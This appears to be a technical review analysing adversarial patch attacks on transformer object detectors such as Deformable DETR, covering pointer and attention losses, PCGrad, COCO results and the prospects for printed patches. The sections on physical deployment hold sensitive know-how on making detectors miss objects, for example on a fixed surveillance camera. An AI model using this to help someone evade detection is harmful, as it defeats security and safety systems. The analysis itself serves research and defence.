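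Because of the change of sign, the outward attack may do its damage by cutting queries off from their surroundings, whereas the inward attack makes them sample the wrong place. The inward loss can't go below zero, which it reaches when every point is on its target. The outward loss has no lower limit because the offsets are unbounded, so sampling points can keep moving until they are outside the image. In OpenMMLab's code, sampling outside the feature map returns zeros. A query whose points have all left the image therefore gathers no information from it in that layer and keeps only its own features through the residual connection.

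The squared distance also gives extreme points a lot of influence. One point ten image widths from the target adds as much to the outward loss as a hundred points one width away. A few distant points could therefore make the loss very low while the others stay where they were.

### How the patch reaches distant queries

The pointer losses count every query in the image, but each query computes its offsets from its own feature vector. To move a distant query's sampling points, the source patch must first change that query's features. Alam and colleagues say the aim is to redirect the points of all tokens, but they do not explain how the patch affects distant ones. Jayasundara and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, write that the source patch redirects the offsets of nearby tokens. An analysis of the architecture suggests that both descriptions are partly right, because the patch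 has two routes with different ranges.

A source patch can influence tokens directly through the backbone, because each feature vector depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the size of this field for common networks. For ResNet-50, the type of backbone that Deformable DETR uses by default, the field is 483 pixels wide at the final stage, so a token there can depend on pixels up to 241 away in each direction. A source patch of 32 by 32 pixels at (400, 400) falls within the field of 16 of the 24 columns and 16 of the 24 rows on the corresponding map, or 256 of the 576 tokens (44%). The two finer maps come from earlier stages of the backbone, where the fields are smaller. The coarsest map has one more convolution, which widens the field to 547 pixels by the paper's formula.

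These figures are upper limits on how far the convolutions can carry the patch's influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence within a receptive field follows a bell curve around the centre, and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. This is because pixels near the centre have many more paths to the output than pixels at the edge. A source patch may therefore greatly change a token 50 pixels away but barely change one 200 pixels away.

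The longer route goes through the encoder. In the first layer, a query that reads from a token near the source patch picks up some of the patch's influence in its feature vector, so it computes different offsets in the next layer. Queries that read from it then pick up the influence too. With offsets of four cells, like those at the start of training, the influence could cross a 768-pixel image in two or three layers on the coarsest map, where four cells span 256 pixels. Four cells span only 32 pixels on the finest map, but every query also has points on the coarse maps.

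The source patch should still influence a query after the query's sampling points have moved to the target. The query no longer samples the area around the patch, but residual connections preserve changes from earlier layers.

If this analysis is right, redirection should be weakest in the first encoder layer, where distant queries have not yet read anything from the patch's neighbourhood. For these queries, the patch can do little to reduce the first layer's share of the inward loss, however long the attacker trains it. Redirection should also work better when every part of the image has a source patch nearby. Alam and colleagues found that adding source patches strengthened the attacks and that evenly spread patches worked better than randomly placed ones, which they attribute to all parts of the frame having equal access to a patch. However, their placement test also spread out the target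 patches, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the source patches' reach.

Their loss gives every layer equal weight, but experiments by Jayasundara and colleagues with whole-image noise suggest that some layers matter more than others. When they attacked DETR's encoder layers one at a time, the last layer was the most vulnerable, with mAP falling to 0.97, compared with 3.60 for the first layer and 7.36 for the third. Attacking all six together lowered mAP to 1.03, so including the earlier layers gave no improvement over attacking the last one alone. A source patch still depends on the earlier layers to carry its influence across the picture, whereas whole-image noise changes the pixels under every token directly.

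### What the attention loss adds

Besides moving the sampling points, the source patch also tries to increase the attention they get. Alongside the pointer loss, both attacks minimise an attention loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{DQR}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{k=1}^{R} a_{lhqdk}.$$

Here $a_{lhqdk}$ is a sampling point's logit, its attention score before the softmax turns the scores into weights. The paper writes $A$ for these scores. Minimising the loss raises the average logit over all sampling points.

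Raising all of a head's logits by the same amount does not change what a query gathers. The softmax makes the head's weights sum to 1, so only the differences between logits matter. For example, suppose a head has four points with logits of (1, 0, 0, 0). The first point has a weight of 0.475 and the others have 0.175 each. Adding 3 to every logit gives (4, 3, 3, 3) and leaves the weights the same, but it raises the average logit from 0.25 to 3.25, so the attention loss improves by 3. The same argument applies to Deformable DETR, where the softmax covers all 16 points of a head across all four maps.

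The attention loss in the deformable attack has the same gradient for every sampling point, however far the point is from the target. Lovisotto and colleagues avoided this problem in Attention-Fool by raising the scores of only one key.

The loss could still have an indirect effect, because the patch can't adjust the logits freely. Each logit is a linear function of the query's feature vector, and a change in that vector raises some logits more than others. If two points start with equal logits and the patch raises one by 3 and the other by 1, the average goes up by 2, as the loss requires, but the weights also go from 50% each to 88% and 12%. The loss doesn't ensure that the favoured point is the one closest to the target. Changing the features also alters the offsets, which could help or hinder the pointer loss.

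How much the weights matter depends on how well the redirection works. If all of a head's points have reached the same target, the weights only determine how the query divides its attention between the four resolutions. If just one of four equally weighted points has reached it, the query gets 25% of its information from there, and raising that point's logit by 3 would increase the share to 87%. A loss could increase this share directly by raising the logits of points near the target relative to the rest. All four attacks by Alam and colleagues include the uniform form of the attention loss, so comparing their results doesn't show whether it contributes anything.

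There is good evidence that changing the relative weights can ruin detection. Jayasundara and colleagues used whole-image noise to push the logits of a DINO detector towards fixed patterns. Random noise of the same strength only lowered the detector's mAP from 56.8 to 56.2. Making a query's logits equal reduced it to 4.73, and reversing their order reduced it to 1.44. Moving the peak to the point with the least attention reduced it to 1.59, and shuffling the logits reduced it to 9.22. Each of these patterns changes the differences between logits, which a uniform increase doesn't. The noise may also have moved the sampling points, since offsets and logits come from the same vector, so the weights may not account for all of the damage.

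### Combining the losses with PCGrad

Because offsets and logits depend on the same feature vector, changing the source pixels to reduce the pointer loss may increase the attention loss. This problem is harder in the standalone patch attack, where the pixels of a single patch must also increase the detector's error. Alam and colleagues handle such conflicts with PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues developed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) for training one network on several tasks.

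Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. PCGrad then replaces each gradient $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j ,$$

which removes the part of $g_i$ that points against the other gradient, $g_j$. If the gradients don't conflict, it leaves them unchanged. The optimiser, which here is the common method Adam, then receives the sum of the modified gradients.

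Suppose a patch had only two adjustable values. The direction that best reduces the pointer loss is (2, 0), and for the attention loss it is (−1, 1). These directions conflict because their dot product, −2, is negative. Their sum, (1, 1), is at right angles to (−1, 1), so a small step along it makes no progress on the attention loss. PCGrad changes the two directions to (1, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 2). To a first approximation, a small step along (1, 2) reduces the pointer loss by as much as a step along the original sum would, and it also reduces the attention loss.

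Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are harmful when one is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step reduce the loss less than expected from the gradient. They don't consider conflict alone harmful, because the plain sum of the gradients is still the right direction for reducing the total loss. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad cancels both and the optimisation stops. They consider this unlikely in practice, since training on random batches makes the gradients noisy.

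*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the losses at every step. In the example above, (1, 2) is 1.5 times the pointer direction plus 2 times the attention direction. The same paper shows that with two losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad can stop at every point where plain summing does, and also at points where the two gradients are directly opposed. PCGrad may therefore change how quickly the attacker gets to a good patch, but it doesn't rule out the poor solutions where plain summing could get stuck.

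The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* plots AP during training with and without PCGrad and reports that the attacks converge faster with PCGrad but don't depend on it. On DeiT-B, by contrast, Patch-Fool benefited from its attention loss only when it used PCGrad.

### Evidence from attention maps

The main evidence that the sampling points move is a set of heatmaps for a few images in Alam and colleagues' paper and the later supplement. Each sequence runs from the clean image through stages of training, which are epochs 1, 25 and 50 in the supplement. The upper row shows how many sampling points the tokens in each part of the image direct at the target area, and the lower row shows the corresponding attention scores. Both increase during training. In one sequence from the collaborative attack, the labels apparently give the detector's AP, which is 47% at epoch 1, 20% at epoch 25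 and 0% at epoch 50, compared with about 50% on clean images.

The upper row supports the central claim that a source patch can redirect sampling points to a chosen place. It is weaker evidence of how far the effect extends, because the maps cover only a few examples and don't give the share of all sampling points that land on the target. Measuring that share for each layer and at different distances from the source patch would test whether the patch reaches distant queries through the encoder.

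The lower row is harder to interpret. If the maps show scores before the softmax, the increase could be uniform, which would leave the weights unchanged. If they show weights after the softmax, the target area would receive more attention simply because more points land there. Either way, the increase doesn't show that the attention loss did anything useful.

The maps also do not establish that redirection caused the fall in AP. The collaborative attack trains the target patch over the same epochs as the source patch, and the target patch's pattern becomes more harmful as more sampling points land on it. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of redirection, an experimenter could keep the finished target patch in the image and return the sampling points to their clean positions. A large recovery in AP would show that the damage depends on redirection. This test would resemble the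 single-token check that Lovisotto and colleagues ran on DETR.

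## How the target patch causes the error, and how the pair is trained

In the collaborative patch attack (CP), the source patch moves the sampling points to the target patch, which carries the harmful pattern. Alam and colleagues optimise the target patch to raise the detector's training loss, which measures how far its boxes and labels are from the correct ones.

### The loss that the target patch raises

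The training loss of DETR, as Carion and colleagues define it, adds up the errors that remain after the matching step has paired objects with predictions at the lowest total cost:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = -\sum_{i} \log p_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in O} B_i .$$

The first sum runs over all the object queries, and $p_i$ is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label for query $i$. That label is "no object" if the query was not matched to an object. The second sum runs only over $O$, the matched queries, and the box term $B_i$ measures how far the predicted box is from the true one.

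If the detector gives a dog a probability of 90%, the class term is 0.11. At 1% it is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The box term is bounded because all box coordinates lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who maximises this loss can therefore raise it more by lowering the probability of the correct class than by shifting a box. False boxes can also raise the loss. DETR divides the class term of "no object" queries by ten, so a confident false box adds only a tenth as much as an equally bad error on a real dog. However, a typical image has many more of these queries than objects.

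Deformable DETR uses 300 object queries and switches the class term to focal loss, which gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right. This changes the balance between the two kinds of error, but the class term still has no upper limit.

The matching step makes the attack harder. If the target patch disrupts the query that detected the dog, this step can assign the dog to another query with a good box, and the loss stays low. To raise the loss much, the patch has to disrupt every query that could have detected the dog.

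Single patches had used the same objective before. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) raised the training loss of YOLOv3, a convolutional detector, with a patch that didn't touch the objects. The patch lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.50 from 55.4 to 13.8, whereas a patch trained with DPatch's objective lowered it to 39.6. DPatch trains the patch to make the detector output a false label at the patch itself. Lee and Kolter suspect that this loss can fall as soon as the detector recognises the patch, even if every other detection survives. Raising the loss on the true labels instead trains the patch to disrupt the detection of every object in the picture. Lee and Kolter's patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-by-416 image, so it covered 4% to 8% of the picture, compared with less than 1% for the patches of Alam and colleagues.

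### Two frames and two masks

The collaborative attack extends the source patch's image equation with a second perturbation frame, $F$, and a second mask, $N$:

$$X' = X + E \otimes M + F \otimes N .$$

$F$ and $N$ do for the target patch what $E$ and $M$ do for the source patch, and the target locations in $N$ are the ones to which the pointer loss pulls the sampling points. Each frame has its own objective:

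| Pixels | What the optimiser minimises | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source patch ($E$) | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ | Moves sampling points to the target and raises their scores |
| Target patch ($F$) | $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ | Raises the detector's training loss |

The two patches affect each other's training because the detector processes an image that contains both, even though the source patch gets no reward for making the detector fail and the target patch gets none for attracting sampling points. When the source patch brings more sampling points to the target, a change in the target's pixels affects more queries, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to those pixels should grow. Before any redirection, a target patch far from every object may have little influence on the loss and therefore a small gradient.

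### From redirected attention to missing boxes

The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* attributes the attack's strength to the source patch, which "magnifies" the target patch so that a small patch is enough. A rough count shows how large this magnification could be. In an image of 768 by 768 pixels, each of the 12,240 encoder queries places 32 sampling points on the feature map of 24 by 24 cells, so each cell gets an average of 680 points per layer. If a source patch moved a tenth of the points on that map to one cell, the cell would get about 39,000, or 58 times the average.

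The damage builds up across the detector's encoder layers. Suppose a token on a dog's back normally gathers information from the dog's head, legs and outline. If 12 of the 16 sampling points in one attention head move to the target patch, and all 16 have equal weight, 75% of what that attention head gathers comes from the patch. Tokens on a bus and on the grass gather much the same information, so tokens from different parts of the picture become more alike. Each token keeps its earlier features through the residual connection, but the next encoder layer starts from the altered tokens and adds more of the target patch's pattern.

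The object queries in the decoder read the encoder's output. In the basic model, the first decoder layer's sampling points are fixed, so the source patch can't move them, but an object query that reads from the dog's position still gets tokens that the encoder has corrupted. In later decoder layers, the source patch can also affect the sampling points. The detector then computes the class scores from the object queries. If the target patch has driven the dog's score low enough, the detector reports no dog.

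This fits the example images in the supplement, where the boxes have most often disappeared completely. But when a query's sampling points move, the query loses information about its own surroundings as well as gathering the target's pattern. The magnification account includes only the effect of the pattern. The inward pointer attack, which has no harmful pattern at the target, can also impair detection if its patches are large enough, so the lost information must matter too. Replacing a trained target patch with a plain grey square and leaving the source patch in place would show how much the pattern contributes.

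### The standalone patch and its conflicting gradients

In the standalone patch attack (SP), the source and target locations are the same. There is only one frame and one mask, $X' = X + F \otimes N$, and the optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} .$$

Every pixel is now optimised for both aims. Suppose that brightening one pixel would lower the pointer loss by 10 units, which helps the attacker, but also lower the detector's training loss by 2, which hurts. Training on the sum of the two effects would brighten the pixel, even though this makes the pattern less harmful. In the collaborative attack, the pixel would belong to only one of the two patches, so only one of the effects would count.

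Because the formula doesn't weight the losses, their relative sizes also matter. The optimiser, Adam, divides each pixel's gradient by its recent typical size, so with separate patches, a pointer loss a hundred times larger than the training loss would not slow the target patch's training. In a standalone patch, the losses are summed before Adam rescales the gradient, so the larger loss would dominate. PCGrad removes direct opposition between the gradients but doesn't make them equal in size.

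Separate patches avoid this conflict, but that alone does not make the pair stronger than a single patch. For the same total area, each patch has only half the pixels, and the source patch has to direct attention some distance away.

### Training on 360 images

Alam and colleagues sampled 360 images for training and 40 for evaluation. They trained the patch pair with Adam for at most 100 iterations, stopping early if the detector's accuracy under attack reached zero. If an iteration is one pass over the training images, the detector processes at most 36,000 images, which takes much less computation than training a detector.

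The 40 evaluation images test whether the patches work on images not used in the optimisation. The paper doesn't say which images the early stopping used. If it used the evaluation images, the results would be slightly optimistic. The evaluation set is also small, with around 280 objects at COCO's average of about seven per image. These are spread over 80 classes, so many classes probably have few examples or none.

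### A source patch for several positions

With several source patches, each position normally gets its own pattern. Alam and colleagues also trained a universal source patch, which is one pattern placed at every source position. In each training step, every copy produces a gradient, and the attacker has to combine these gradients into one update. One method averages them, and the other uses only the longest one. If two copies of a two-pixel patch had gradients of (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the first method would give (1, 0.5) and the second would give (3, 0).

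Sharing a pattern made little difference to the collaborative attack. On a scale of 0 to 100, the supplement gives an AP of 0.4 with separate patterns, 0.2 with averaging and 0.0 with the largest gradient. These scores are too close to zero to rank the methods. Differences are easier to see in the pointer attacks, where AP is higher, but the results are mixed. Sharing slightly strengthened the inward attack, lowering AP from 15.6 to 13.2 with averaging and 11.6 with the largest gradient. It slightly weakened the outward attack, raising AP from 6.6 to 11.6 and 7.9, respectively.

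Alam and colleagues present the universal patch as a step towards a T-shirt that works wherever its wearer stands. They tested several copies in the picture at once, at chosen positions. But a shirt appears in one place at a time and passes through many positions that the training did not include.

### What the attacker has to know

The collaborative attack requires the detector's weights, its training loss, labelled images and the position of the target patch in the image. Requiring the weights is a real restriction, because the source patch exploits the particular layers that predict the offsets. The training loss is a weaker requirement, because for a published detector it is usually public too, and an attacker without it could try a similar loss.

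Only training the target patch requires labels, and the detector's predictions can replace them. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, used predictions on clean images in place of true labels. Anyone with the detector's weights can do the same with their own photographs.

The target's fixed position is the hardest requirement to meet in the physical world. The pointer loss pulls sampling points towards fixed image coordinates, such as pixel (100, 100), regardless of where the target patch is. If the camera turns and the image shifts by 40 pixels, about 5% of the width of a 768-pixel image, a target patch 32 pixels wide no longer covers any of its old position. The source patch would still direct attention to the old coordinates. Some effect might survive, because the backbone spreads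 the target's influence beyond its edges and the coarsest feature map has cells 64 pixels wide. A larger target patch would tolerate a larger shift.

The collaborative attack therefore suits a fixed surveillance camera much better than one on a car or drone. An attacker would still need to know the camera's view well enough to predict where an object on the ground will appear in the image the detector receives, after any cropping or resizing.

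Alam and colleagues propose a printed T-shirt as the source patch and a static object, such as a bag or a tent, as the target patch. They suggest that the other three attacks need only the shirt, but the inward and standalone attacks also direct sampling points to fixed coordinates. If someone wearing a standalone patch walks across the scene, the patch moves away from the place it was trained to draw attention to.

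### From edited images to printed patches

In all their experiments, Alam and colleagues edit digital images. They say in the supplement that the patches can pass as a faint camera flicker or a tiny pattern on a shirt, but a printed patch would have to work under conditions they didn't test.

A printer can only produce a limited range of colours, but Alam and colleagues add their perturbation to the image without limiting its magnitude, and they don't mention clipping the result to valid colours. Clipping could weaken the attack considerably. Lee and Kolter's patch reduced mAP to 0.25 without clipping but only to 13.8 with it, although some of that difference is because the clipped patch also had to work at random positions, sizes and angles. To use a printed patch, the attacker would also have to train it to replace the pixels behind it instead of adding to them.

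A printed patch also works less well at a distance, where it covers fewer pixels. If a person 1.7 metres tall fills 300 pixels of the image's height, a patch 32 pixels wide is about 18 centimetres across on the shirt, and each of its pixels is about 6 millimetres wide. At twice the distance, the patch covers only 16 by 16 pixels, and the camera blends neighbouring colours. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this blending as a cause of weaker attacks, because it smooths away fine patterns. In phone-camera tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's AP under attack by a printed patch rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres.

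Viewing angle can matter even more. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed each from about 305 viewpoints on average. They compared the results with those of a flat digital patch warped to fit each view. From less than a metre away and at an angle of 45 degrees or more, the digital patch succeeded in 59.85% of cases and the printed patch in 0.19%. Averaged over all views, the rates were much closer, at 51.72% and 45.26%. The model was an image classifier, so the figures don't apply directly to detectors.

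The usual remedy is to train the patch on randomly rotated, scaled, tilted and brightened copies of itself, a method called expectation over transformation. Yuan and Zhang found that patches trained without it had almost no robustness to changes of view in rendered scenes. The geometric changes provided most of the benefit, while blur and noise alone provided almost none. Alam and colleagues don't describe such training. For a shirt, the attacker would also have to allow for folds in the fabric. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, simulate creases while optimising a patch, but they test the patch digitally, on classifiers, and at a far larger size relative to the image.

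Results with single printed patches vary widely. Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed detections through a webcam but had less influence on distant objects, which is a bad sign for attacks that need a patch to affect objects elsewhere in the image. Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet up, and called their printed patches "entirely ineffective", though they cautioned that their tests were not comprehensive. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reported that printed patches substantially lowered a detector's scores for vehicles in aerial video. The patch design that did best in its digital tests was generally not the best outdoors.

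A collaborative attack succeeds only when both printed patches work at the same time. If each worked in 60% of video frames and their failures were independent, both would work in only 36%. The shirt and the static object would also be at different distances and angles from the camera, and a passerby could block either from view.

A convincing physical test would film a person in the printed shirt walking through a scene with the printed target in place, and count missed detections among people and objects that carry no patch. It would repeat the walk with neither patch, with each patch alone, and with ordinary printed patterns of the same size, since a busy shirt or a large bag could affect detection anyway. Moving the target patch a short distance would test whether the attack depends on the coordinates used in training. The experimenters have the detector's weights, so they could also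 record what share of its sampling points lands on the target in each frame.

Methods from existing work can make such a test repeatable. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle with a patch 24 centimetres wide. Bagley and colleagues display patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, so they can swap patterns without changing the pose or position. The cardboard figures would suit the first comparisons between patches, but testing the claim about a walking person requires a real shirt on a moving person.

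## What the attack does on the COCO benchmark

Alam and colleagues tested their attacks on Deformable DETR with 40 photographs from COCO, scaled to 768 by 768 pixels. The collaborative and standalone attacks both reduced the detector's AP from about 50 on the clean images to 0 while changing less than 0.4% of the image. That drop is too large to blame on the small sample. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* also claims that faint noise over the whole image doesn't affect the detector, but later experiments contradict this.

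### Patch size

The patches ranged from 12 by 12 pixels, or 0.02% of the image, to 48 by 48, or 0.39%. The standalone attack and the two pointer attacks used one patch per image. The collaborative attack needs two, so Alam and colleagues made each smaller to keep the total patch area about the same. For example, two patches of 34 by 34 pixels cover about as much as one of 48 by 48.

The collaborative and standalone attacks reached an AP of 0 even with smaller patches. The inward and outward pointer attacks needed larger ones. The baseline designed for dense attention did little damage at any patch size. In the supplement's tests with several patches, AP ended below 2 under the collaborative and standalone attacks, between 3 and 22 under the pointer attacks, and between 40 and 49 under the baseline.

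A patch of 12 by 12 pixels has only 432 colour values, three for each pixel, and part of its strength may come from how far those values can move. Alam and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.22, multiplied by 0.95 every ten steps. Adam changes each value by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so a value can move by up to about 17.7 over 100 steps. The supplement describes standardised inputs, in which black and white are only about 4.4 units apart. If the patches used the same scale and were not clipped, a colour value could move several times the distance from black to white, beyond what any camera or image file can produce.

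The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, a plain patch of the same size that only raises the detector's training loss and ignores the sampling points. The dense-attention baseline can't replace it, because it targets the wrong kind of attention. In the tests of the Localized Query Attack, a plain patch on each person lowered Deformable DETR's precision by more than 36 points. A plain patch away from the objects would probably do less, but without that test, the patch-size results can't show how much of the damage comes from moving the sampling points.

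### Depth and model variants

Alam and colleagues also varied the number of attention layers and found that deeper detectors were harder to attack. They had expected this, reasoning that a deeper model learns more complex relationships among its tokens.

Each extra encoder layer gives the patch's disturbance another step in which to reach distant queries, which should strengthen the attack. But the pointer loss also covers every layer, so the same few pixels have to move more sampling points. The finding suggests that this extra work outweighs the extra reach, although a detector with more layers may just be better at its task and start with a higher AP. The paper doesn't specify whether the experimenters trained a new detector for each depth or removed layers from a finished one. Removing layers would damage the detector before any attack, so a fair comparison needs the clean AP at each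 depth.

The supplement defines five variants of Deformable DETR, but doesn't list AP under attack for each. They differ in ways that should matter to an attacker:

| Variant | Change from the base model | Encoder tokens at 768 × 768 | Sampling points per query and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale | Uses only the feature map with cells of 32 by 32 pixels | 576 | 32 |
| Single scale, DC5 | Same, with twice the resolution | 2,304 | 32 |
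| Base | None | 12,240 | 128 |
| Iterative box refinement | Each decoder layer corrects the boxes of the one before | 12,240 | 128 |
| Two-stage | Takes the decoder's starting boxes from the encoder's output | 12,240 | 128 |

The single-scale variant should be the easiest to redirect, because moving a sampling point by 0.37 of the image's width means shifting it about 9 cells on the variant's only map, compared with 36 on the base model's finest map. In the two-stage variant, the source patch can also move the first decoder layer's sampling points, which are fixed in the base model. This is because the variant's starting boxes depend on the encoder's output, which the patches have already disturbed. Both predictions are based only on the architecture, and scores for each variant would test them. The abstract of *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports 0 AP on COCO without naming a variant.

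### What 40 images can establish

This test used 40 images, while COCO's full validation set has 5,000. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a score from 40 images has about 11 times the random error of a score from the full set. As a rough guide, if a detector finds half the objects, the standard error of that fraction is 3 percentage points with 280 objects and 0.3 points with 35,000, the number expected in 5,000 images. The real errors are larger because objects in the same photograph tend to be detected or missed together.

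Averaging AP over classes makes results from a small sample even noisier. Suppose 40 of COCO's 80 classes appear in the test images, and the giraffe class has only one example. If the detector misses that giraffe, the class's AP drops from 100 to 0 and the overall AP falls by 2.5 points.

The clean AP of 50 suggests this, since it is well above the 44.5 that a standard Deformable DETR reaches on 5,000 images.

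A fall from 50 to 0 on 40 images is enough to show that the attack nearly always works on images like these, with this detector and these patch positions. If the patches left even one image in ten unaffected, a random sample of 40 would have only a 1.5% chance of including none of those images. However, the sample is too small to rank two attacks that differ by a few points, such as the inward and outward pointer attacks at similar patch sizes.

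The result of an attack depends on which 360 images the attacker trains on and perhaps on the patch's starting colours, but Alam and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs. Five runs with different training images would take little effort and would show whether the close curves for different patch sizes really differ.

Alam and colleagues also don't mention excluding boxes that overlap a patch, which the Attention-Fool experiments did. But hidden objects and false boxes at the patch can't explain an AP of 0. If objects were spread evenly, a patch that covers 0.39% of each image would hide the centre of about one object in 280. False boxes at the patch would mostly lower the AP of the classes they name, so a confident false "bird" in all 40 images would greatly reduce the AP for birds but not for other classes. These effects matter more for mid-range APs, where they could account for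 a few points.

The choice of detector limits the result more than the scoring does. Deformable DETR is the only single-view detector in the paper, and Alam and colleagues trained and tested the patches on it. The other system they attacked combines several camera views and is also built on a deformable transformer. These tests don't show whether the patches would work on other deformable detectors, such as DINO. COCO photographs also come in many shapes and must be stretched, cropped or padded to fit a square, and Alam and colleagues don't say which they did.

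### Why scores from different papers do not form a ranking

Later papers put AP figures from different attacks in one table anyway. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a whole-image noise attack called AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient). The paper reports DETR at 4.1 mAP under AFOG and 21.0 under Attention-Fool, and Jayasundara and colleagues repeat both figures next to their own 0.97.

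AFOG's lower score in the table doesn't establish that it is better designed than Attention-Fool, because the two attacks were tested under very different conditions. Attention-Fool changed only a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image, while AFOG could change the whole image. Attention-Fool's 21.0 comes from 100 images on which DETR scored 53.0 before the attack, and AFOG's 4.1 comes from 5,000 images on which DETR scored 42.1. The table also gives Attention-Fool's number of iterations as 10 to 150, although its DETR patches took 1,000 steps.

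| Attack | Detector | Images | Clean AP | What the attacker may change | Optimised for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative patches | Deformable DETR | 40 | about 50 | Up to 0.39% of pixels, without a limit on the change | Many images at once |
| Attention-Fool | DETR-R50 | 100 | 53.0 | One patch of up to 64 by 64 pixels, any colour | One image |
| AFOG | Deformable DETR | 5,000 | 44.5 | Every pixel, by at most 8/255 | One image |
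| Attention corruption | DINO with a Swin-L backbone | 5,000 | 56.8 | Every pixel, by at most 8/255 | One image |

The last column matters as much as the number of pixels. Noise made for one picture can exploit that picture's particular objects, but a shared patch has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen. This is harder, which makes the collaborative attack's 0 AP more impressive.

The two whole-image attacks can be compared more safely because Jayasundara and colleagues adopted AFOG's setup, with the same budget and ten iterations, and the clean scores match to the decimal. Yahn and colleagues call their images COCO's "test-dev" split, but the matching number of images and scores suggest that both teams used the validation set.

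### How AFOG works

AFOG raises the detector's error directly, without reference to the attention inside the detector. The "attention" in its name is a map that belongs to the attack and controls how strongly the noise acts at each pixel. At iteration $k$ the altered image is

$$x_k = \Pi\,(x + G_k \otimes P_k),$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $P_k$ is the noise, $G_k$ is the map, and $\otimes$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The operation $\Pi$ cuts back any change larger than the budget, here 0.031, or about 8/255.

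The attack starts with random noise and a map filled with ones. It treats the detector's boxes and labels for the clean image as correct, so the attacker needs no human labels. Each iteration computes how the noise and the map affect the detector's agreement with that clean output. It moves every noise value by a fixed step in the direction that reduces agreement, and adjusts the map by a normalised gradient. Ten iterations on Deformable DETR took 1.63 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and produced an average change of about 4.4 colour levels.

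The map helps, but most of the damage doesn't depend on it. Across the detectors in the study, the map improved the attack's result by 15.1% on average and 30.6% at most. AFOG leaves Deformable DETR with 4.8 mAP. Even if the largest improvement applied there, the same attack without the map would leave it with only about 7 mAP.

A variant called AFOG-V replaces the recorded output with an empty list and pushes the detector towards finding nothing. It reduced Deformable DETR to 1.5 mAP. Another variant, AFOG-F, encourages false detections, which reduced the same detector to 7.1 mAP.

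When AFOG fails, the detector most often still finds the main subject of the picture. In two such failures on DETR, Yahn and colleagues found that tokens on that object still attended to the rest of it. In the successful example, this attention within the object had broken down, which was an unintended side effect of the attack.

### The attention corruption attack

Jayasundara and colleagues designed their attack to cause that collapse. The attack runs the detector once on the clean image and selects the tokens inside every box with a confidence above 0.5. For those tokens, it creates a corrupted copy of the attention logits in the last encoder layer, for example with all logits equal. It then changes the pixels step by step to reduce the squared difference between the detector's actual logits and the corrupted ones. Each step changes a colour value by at most 2/255, and the total change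 is at most 8/255. The attack does not use the boxes or labels after the initial selection.

In a DINO detector, each logit belongs to a sampling point, so the attack changes how much weight each point gets. Unlike the source patch, it is not designed to move the points to a chosen place.

On DINO with a Swin-L backbone, Jayasundara and colleagues compare the 1.44 mAP left by their best pattern, which reverses the order of the logits, with AFOG's 7.3. They conclude that targeting attention is more effective. Their comparison leaves out AFOG-V. The next table adds it, beside the pattern with equal logits, which they tested on eight detectors:

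| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V | Equal logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | not tested |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
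| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

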